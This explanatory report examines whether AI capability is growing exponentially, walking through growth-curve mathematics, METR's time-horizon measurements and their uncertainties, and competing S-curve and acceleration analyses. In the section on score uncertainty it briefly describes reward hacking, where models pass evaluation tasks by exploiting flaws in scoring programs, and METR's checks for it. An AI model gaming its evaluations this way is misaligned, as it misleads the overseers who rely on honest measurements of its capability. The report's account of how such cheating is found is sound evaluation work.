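# Is AI Growth Exponential, and How Does Public Attention Respond?

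## What does exponential growth mean, and what is being measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating, programming or reading an X-ray. The best-known examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, such systems have become more capable and have spread quickly, and people often call both trends exponential.

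Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage in each equal period, although in everyday speech "exponential" means little more than "very fast". Exponential growth can be slow. Money in a savings account at 2% annual interest grows exponentially but takes 35 years to double. A shop whose sales triple in its first month and rise by 10% in its second is growing fast, but not exponentially. Whether AI is growing exponentially therefore depends on what is being measured and whether that measure rises by a constant percentage. The same is true of public interest in AI and public worry about it.

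### The shapes

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. With y for the quantity and t for time:

y = a + bt

Here a is the starting amount and b is the amount added each period. If someone puts $100 a month in a drawer, their savings grow linearly. The percentage growth falls each month because $100 is a shrinking share of the total.

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period:

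y = a·e^(rt)

The number e is about 2.718, and r is the growth rate. The quantity's doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. It doesn't depend on the starting amount a, so going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000. At r = 0.1 per month, the quantity doubles about every seven months, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024 in just under six years.

Logistic growth, or the S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling and then levels off:

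y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−t0)))

K is the ceiling. At time t0 the curve is at half of K and reaches its inflection point, where growth per period is largest. A rumour spreads through a school in roughly this way, moving quickly while most pupils have yet to hear it, then slowing once few are left to tell.

Superexponential growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The textbook case is the hyperbola:

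y = b / (T − t)

Each doubling takes half the time left before the date T. If T is eight years away, the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two years, and the third takes one year. The formula gives an infinite value at T.

Most of these kinds of growth fit one equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a form common in economics, in which the speed of growth depends on the level already reached: dy/dt = k·y^p. (Ord writes r for the exponent; p avoids a clash with the growth rate above.) With p = 0, the level makes no difference and growth is linear. With p = 1, the speed is proportional to the level and growth is exponential. Any p above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and p = 2 gives the earlier formula with T. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models takes the infinity literally, since something will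 stop the real process before T. Some superexponential growth also stays finite at every date. For example, if the speed is y·ln y, the doubling time keeps shrinking but the quantity never becomes infinite.

Growth can speed up without being exponential or superexponential. A dropped stone falls farther in each second than in the one before, but the distance it has fallen rises with the square of time, so each doubling of that distance takes longer than the last. Under exponential growth the doubling time stays constant, and under superexponential growth it shrinks (*Jolting Technologies*, 2025).

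A logarithmic axis makes that check easy to do by eye. Each step up an ordinary axis adds the same amount (0, 5, 10, 15), while each step up a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). MathBench's *Why does log-transformation unbend the plot of exponential growth?*, a teaching page from the University of Maryland, uses the example of a colony of bacteria that starts from one cell and keeps doubling. The colony gains one cell, then two, then four, so its graph curves upwards on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis the graph is a straight line, because every doubling takes up the same height. Taking logarithms of y = a·e^(rt) gives ln y = ln a + rt, which is a line with slope r. Linear growth bends downwards on a logarithmic axis, an S-curve runs nearly straight and then flattens, and superexponential growth bends upwards.

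### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The S-curve starts with the same growth rate as an exponential, but its rate falls gradually. At level y the growth rate is r(1 − y/K), where r is the initial rate and K is the ceiling. The curve grows at 99% of its initial rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% at the halfway point.

Suppose an app spreads through a town of 10,000 people, all of whom will eventually use it. It has 100 users today, and without a ceiling the number would double every year. The S-curve then gives 198 users after one year, 388 after two and 748 after three, where pure doubling would give 200, 400 and 800. An exponential drawn through the S-curve's count for today and its count for year three misses the two counts in between by less than 2%. Few real measurements are precise enough to reveal an error that small. Yet by year seven the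 same exponential gives about 10,900 users, more than the town's population, while the S-curve gives about 5,600.

The slowdown is also easy to miss because the yearly additions keep rising long after the percentage growth starts to fall. In the town, they don't peak until the seventh year. The curve on an ordinary graph gets steeper until then, so an observer could reasonably report that growth was still accelerating.

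*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is hard to predict where a sigmoid, or S-curve, will level off. The curve's equation multiplies a growth factor, r·y, by a damping factor, 1 − y/K, where y is the current level, r is the growth rate and K is the ceiling. While y is small compared with K, the damping factor is almost exactly 1 whatever the value of K. Early data therefore provide a lot of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling or the date of the inflection point.

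Even when we know that a curve is logistic, it can be hard to estimate its ceiling from partial data. The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* tests this with made-up data from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, plus a little random error. The fitting software found no answer when given only points from the lower half of the curve. When the points reached up to 88% of the ceiling, it found answers, but its estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.

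### What the curve plots

A growth curve for AI has to plot a specific quantity. Several are in common use, and they can follow quite different trends.

Capability is what an AI system can do, as measured by tests or by results in real work. A program that can do an hour of a bookkeeper's invoice checking is more capable than one that can do only a minute of it. One widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long it takes a human expert, at which a system is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Other tests give the percentage of questions a system answers correctly.

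Growth in the resources that go into an AI system is different from growth in its capability. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that exponential growth in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) may bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth or anything in between. The relationship is unclear partly because capability has no natural scale.

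Adoption is the share or number of people or firms that use AI at all. Using a chatbot once can be enough to count, but how recent that use must be varies by measure. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), an analysis from the OECD's AI policy site, compares its own count of monthly visitors with a Eurostat survey, which includes anyone who used AI in the past three months, and with Microsoft's estimate, which covers the past six. If the bookkeeper last used a chatbot four months ago, she would count as a user over the six-month period but not the three-month one.

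Intensity of use is how often, how much and at what cost people who have adopted AI use it. If the bookkeeper goes from asking one question a week to spending a whole afternoon on invoices with AI, intensity rises while adoption stays the same. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) treats more users and heavier use as two dimensions of one process, with revenue as a measure of both combined. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI; LLM stands for large language model.) Total use is the number of users multiplied by the average use per person, so if the number of users rises by half and each user does twice as much, total use triples. Total use can therefore keep growing exponentially for years after nearly everyone has signed up.

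Public attention is how much people notice, search for, read about or discuss a subject. Someone who reads an article about AI may be alarmed, curious, amused or looking for a bargain, and a count of readers or searches doesn't show which.

Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a subject. If a pollster asks the bookkeeper about AI and she says she fears for her job, her answer counts as concern, even though she might not have thought about AI that day without being asked.

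Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others, especially when they name issues unprompted. The same bookkeeper, asked for the country's most important problem, may say "prices" and never mention AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI risk, separates salience from support for regulation, which can be broad even when the issue ranks low.

Pollsters have two main ways of asking what matters to people, and both have flaws. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain their research, notes that respondents who rate issues one by one can call every issue very important, although nobody can think hard about more than a handful. Asking respondents to name the most important problem makes them choose, but their answers mix how much they care about an issue with how far conditions fall short of what they want. *On the Salience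 of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) separates the two. Safe drinking water, for example, is important to almost everyone, but almost nobody names it as a problem where the water is already safe. An issue's rank also depends on what else is happening. When a war ends or a recession lifts, people who would have named it name another problem, so the salience of AI could rise in a year when nobody had changed their mind about AI.

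### Units and ceilings

Some of these measures have natural units, such as people for users, dollars for revenue, and hours for time horizons. Twice as many dollars is twice as much revenue, so a doubling time for revenue has a definite meaning. This isn't true of test scores, because a system that scores 80 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 40. Worry also lacks a natural unit, so pollsters count the people who say they are worried, which measures how widespread worry is but not how intense it is.

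A share cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially indefinitely. This limit applies to the percentage of the population that uses AI, the percentage that worries about it, and the percentage that names it as the top problem. A share that stands at 20% can double only twice, to 40% and then 80%. This is one reason new technologies usually spread through a population along something like an S-curve. Percentage scores on tests have the same limit. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects to exponential curves drawn through such scores, because any such curve must eventually pass 100%. The objection is sound for the scores, but AI systems can keep improving after their scores reach the limit.

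Counts of people also have a ceiling, though a more distant one, and minutes of use per person cannot exceed the length of a day. Dollars of revenue and hours of task length have no such fixed limit, but something else may still stop their growth.

### Why the shape matters

Curves that start at the same level and growth rate can soon be far apart. Each curve in the table starts at 10 and initially grows as fast as an exponential that doubles every year.

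| Shape | After 1 year | After 3 years | Time to reach 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17 | 31 | 5 years 9 months |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 100 | 19 | 53 | 2 years 10 months |
| Exponential | 20 | 80 | 2 years 4 months |
| Hyperbolic | 33 | no value: infinite after 17 months | 1 year 2 months |

After a year, the logistic and exponential curves differ by less than the error in many surveys. After three years, the logistic curve is at 53 and the exponential at 80. Suppose a parliament needs two and a half years to pass a law and wants it in force before the quantity reaches 50. If parliament starts today, the law will be four months early under logistic growth, two months late under exponential growth, and more than a year late under hyperbolic growth. Voters who wait for visible effects before they take an interest have the same timing problem.

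Forecasts remain uncertain even when the shape of the growth curve is known. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth, margins of error widen so fast that a middle forecast may be of little use for decisions. A quantity that doubles every six months grows 64-fold in three years, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold. For that reason, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a guide to the non-profit METR's time-horizon measurements, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than its latest point. At a steady doubling time, a system that can handle 16-hour tasks is only a few months ahead of one that can handle 12-hour tasks, whereas a change in the doubling time alters the forecast date of every later milestone.

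## How fast has the length of tasks AI can complete grown?

The best-known evidence that AI capability is growing exponentially is METR's chart of time horizons, which plots the length of software task that each new AI system can complete. By METR's figures, that length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2023. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. It is funded mainly by private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* The big AI companies, whose models it evaluates, give it free computing credits but no cash.

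### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, because that scale works for both three-second and eight-hour tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script, one of the shortest tasks, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data files from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

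METR first hires professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them doing the tasks. It gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody has tried or finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

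AI agents then attempt the tasks. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it use tools, for example to run code it has written. Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and, more recently, six. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

Agents usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which has the same S shape as the growth curve of that name but here runs downwards, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom:

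p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. The slope β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. (METR writes the same formula as p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).) For each agent, METR finds the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and fails most likely. METR gives less weight to tasks that are close variants of one another, so that a large family of similar tasks doesn't dominate the result.

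The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

horizon = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, this gives h·(1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent attempts the same number of tasks at each of five lengths, with the invented success rates below.

| Human time | Observed success | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 85% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 15% | 20% |
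| 16 hours | 8% | 6% |

The best fit has h at about one hour and β at about 1, so the agent's 50% horizon is about one hour and its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, about 15 minutes.

METR then plots each agent's 50% horizon, on a logarithmic axis, against its model's release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### From two seconds to twelve hours

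Kwa and colleagues tested models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Over the whole period, it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The horizon for o3 was above the trend line, which suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024.

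In January 2026 METR released a second version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228, and raised the number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old one. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with 109 on the old suite. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old scores for the three earliest models.

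Part of this faster growth came from the change in tasks. Two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new suite than on the old one, while GPT-5, from 2025, scored 55% higher. Lower early scores and higher late ones make the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better.

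The table gives some scores from the second version. The Claude models are from Anthropic and the others are from OpenAI.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
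| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The horizon grew about 200-fold between the first row and the last, in just under three years. It doubled between seven and eight times, or once every four and a half months.

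By then the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in March, a METR staff member had already doubted that colleagues could create new software tasks fast enough to measure the true horizons of AI agents through the end of the year.

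On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take humans far longer than those in the earlier suites. It also reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that results were weaker on work that calls for judgment.

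The horizon grows about threefold a year if it doubles every seven months, and about sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days, or 4.3 months. From their trend, Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029 as their central estimate, or in about 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. Growing from 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours takes just under four doublings. AI would therefore reach a month-long horizon in spring 2028 at seven months per doubling, or in mid-2027 at 4.3 months.

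### How uncertain the scores are

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means randomly drawing a new sample from the existing tasks and runs, recalculating the horizon, and repeating this thousands of times. The interval is wide if the result changes a lot depending on which tasks are in the sample. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

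The upper end is especially uncertain because the suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but no task in the second version was over 30 hours long. It had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.5 on the first suite, where the horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval ran up to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR attributed this to the shortage of long tasks and said that the top of the range probably didn't reflect the model's real ability. Adding long tasks in the second suite lowered the upper end of that model's interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

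Because there are so few long tasks, a few results can substantially change a model's time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing a few public research-engineering tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR suspects the difference is mostly noise from the small number of tasks.

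The human times are uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks in the second version that take eight hours or more, METR had measured times for only five and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Errors of this size probably inflate the scores of the best models. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated their length, so the longest tasks are likely to be shorter than listed. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

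An error that affects all the long tasks in the same direction would also distort the recent trend. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon doubles about four times in a year. If the long tasks that the newest models can do take people half as long as METR thinks, those models' horizons would also be half as long. That would remove one of the four doublings and lengthen the doubling time to about 120 days. The trend since 2019 would change much less, because one doubling is a small part of the roughly twelve between GPT-2 and o3. Tom Cunningham pointed out that such errors could lead METR to misjudge how much growth sped up in 2025, according to a METR article on the 2025 paper's limitations by a colleague who was one of its lead authors.

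On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so METR had overstated strong models' horizons. It had usually understated those of weak models. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The table's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the other five come from January and don't.

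Models can also cheat by getting a pass without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Counting these runs as passes would overstate what a model can do, so METR searches the runs for signs of cheating, both automatically and by hand. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles the scores. This checking is one reason an evaluation that should take about a day usually takes at least one or two weeks. Some of the tasks METR changed or removed in January 2026 had been easy to cheat on.

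The doubling time is more certain than any single model's score because many of the errors affect all models in the same direction. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, for example, every horizon comes out too long, but the trend line doesn't get steeper. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though individual horizons changed much more. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours instead of 12, the forecast date of a month-long horizon would be only about five and a half months later, at 131 days per doubling.

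### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model that succeeded half the time on two-hour tasks could therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes. But the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days.

The gap is wide because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. In the formula, a slope β of 1 makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a smaller β makes it even shorter. The decline is gradual partly because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent reaches 80% only when tasks are short enough that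 few of them are too hard for it.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores this explanation. If the risk of such a mistake is the same for every minute a task would take a human, the chance of success halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length. An agent with a 50% chance on a one-hour task would have a 25% chance on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of about 19 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a wider gap, as one would expect if tasks of equal length also vary in difficulty.

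The method probably exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Good models sometimes fail very easy tasks, but a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no chance. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, so it falls to 80% at shorter tasks and to 50% at longer ones. METR tested the effect by recalculating the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better. The 80% figure also isn't an independent check on the 50% figure, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers.

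Many uses of AI need a success rate far above 80%, but METR doesn't publish time horizons at a 99% success rate. To measure them, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost all free of errors. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a person would take, not how long the AI system works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. The parts of its long tasks depend on one another, as when fixing one bug in a complicated program reveals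 the next.

The comparison is with a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. When METR tested some repair tasks on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An eight-hour task on METR's scale may therefore take an employee who knows the project only an hour or two.

The scores also apply mainly to software work. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In a note, the lead author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. On METR's first software suite, its horizon was about two hours.

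A horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do. A system with a 12-hour horizon would fail many tasks shorter than 12 hours, so an employer can't hand all of them over to it, and some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work that AI can take over. A person may have to step in half as often, but each failure is likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

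Horizons of months or years would be even harder to interpret. Most projects of that length involve working with other people, while the tasks in METR's first two suites are self-contained and involve no conversation with a human. An AI system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to complete a three-year project alone. According to the lead author's note, tasks of this kind can't show which.

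## Can the data tell exponential growth from an S-curve or from faster growth?

Researchers using much the same data have variously concluded that AI progress is a steady exponential, that it is an S-curve already past its inflection point, and that it is speeding up. Measurements of models since early 2026 contradict the simplest version of the S-curve, and most measures show progress speeding up in 2024. The data can't yet show whether growth then settled at a faster constant rate or is still accelerating. Part of the disagreement is about units, because the same progress can be a straight line on one scale and an exponential on another.

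### An S-curve that has passed its midpoint

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to them:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is a model's horizon, d is its release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and the timing. The best fit puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025. If that is right, the horizon's monthly gains were already shrinking when the paper came out in February 2026.

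The S-curve fits the 15 horizons more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimize errors in the horizon itself, while METR chose its line to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of three minutes instead of two seconds, it is wrong by a factor of 90, yet the squared error is only 9. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by a tenth produces a squared error about 20 times as large. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

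METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It also warns that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce very different ceilings, which is the problem Sandberg and colleagues describe. This sensitivity weakens the case for an inflection point in June 2025, but it also means METR's data can't rule out a somewhat higher ceiling.

Later models offer a better test. Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The longest horizon that month was between those of o3, released in April, and GPT-5, released in August. On the task suite METR used at the time, o3's horizon was 92 minutes and GPT-5's was 137 minutes. (METR's 2025 paper gives o3 110 minutes.) The curve's ceiling must therefore be roughly three to four and a half hours. In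 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, METR published a horizon above that range, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model isn't among the paper's 15. That score alone proves little, since the lower end of its uncertainty interval was 1 hour 49 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours. METR measured it on the second version of its suite, where o3 scores two hours and GPT-5 about three and a half, so the equivalent ceiling there is four to seven hours. The model's interval starts at five hours, so chance in the choice of tasks could still explain why its horizon is above the ceiling. METR's method of fitting curves probably can't explain it. When METR tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length, the reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by at most 35%, which would leave Claude Opus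 4.6 at nearly eight hours. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours, the most that the suite can measure reliably. The horizon had more than quadrupled since GPT-5, over a period when growth in hours should have been fading if it followed the S-curve.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It separates a system's base ability from what it gains through reasoning. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the first was OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The model multiplies the two parts:

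h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Base ability b and reasoning ability r each follow their own S-curve, and r is set to zero for models that don't reason. A bakery's output works the same way if the owner first buys faster ovens and later adds night shifts. Daily output is loaves per hour times hours per day, so it can keep climbing after the ovens stop improving. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then by a shrinking percentage until the last one, and then levels off.

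Fitted to METR's data, the model has an inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and at 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens, so the horizons from early 2026 barely test it. It also has more adjustable parameters than METR's straight line, and Ge and colleagues could evaluate it only on the same 15 AI models used to fit it. They describe a plateau as plausible but not proven, and say that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would prevent it.

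The evidence since July 2026 is thin, but most of it counts against a plateau. METR's update in November found that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* bears more directly on base ability, because it measures the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). Using data up to April 2026, the same team had forecast that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now roughly estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is already at 15 to 40 minutes. Training a model to reason may also improve its immediate answers, so this isn't quite the base ability that Ge and colleagues had in mind, but the result is hard to reconcile with base progress that has been fading since 2024.

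Naam, however, reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The figure covers real work inside the company, which is messier than tests.

### A break in the trend in 2024

The case that progress has sped up rests on more than one measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four:

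- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five were smooth curves that could only bend upwards: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The horizons were already in logarithms, so a straight line means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means much faster growth.

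A flexible curve can nearly always be made to match the past, so Epoch judged the curves on their forecasts. It fitted each curve to only the early data, such as ECI scores up to June 2024, and compared the predictions with the results of later models. Then it added the next model to the data, refitted the curve and repeated the comparison, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch recorded errors for forecasts ranging from the next release to a year ahead. It had decided beforehand to use six-month forecasts as the main test, because six months was long enough to count as a real forecast and short enough for the few years of data available. The main conclusions stayed the same when Epoch tried four ways of choosing the data points, including one that used only record-setting models and one that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

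Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration, and the two separate lines gave the best forecasts for those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Measured in hours, that is one exponential followed by another with a shorter doubling time, which isn't the same as superexponential growth. But several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

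WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line gave the best forecasts, with no sign of a break. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's tight limits differ from the conditions in which companies now train their models. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a real break could be hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have worked hardest to improve. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

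In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models starts nearly 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

Progress may have sped up again since. In autumn 2026, METR investigated Anthropic's progress. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi notes that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos, and that the case for a lasting speed-up depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

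Epoch's public scores are just as ambiguous. The record ECI score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 18 points a year, compared with 13 a year over the previous 13 months. But no model had beaten the June record by mid-August. If the period is extended to mid-August, the pace falls to 14 points a year and the second speed-up almost disappears.

The faster pace could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If so, the trend is an exponential with a fast stretch in the middle, and a curve fitted to that stretch will overestimate later growth.

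### Why the horizon might have to grow superexponentially

There is also a theoretical argument for superexponential growth. A fully general AI system could do tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth, however fast, gives only a finite horizon at any date. So if such a system is ever built, the horizon must grow superexponentially at some point before then. In a note published by METR, one of the researchers who led the time-horizon paper calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be.

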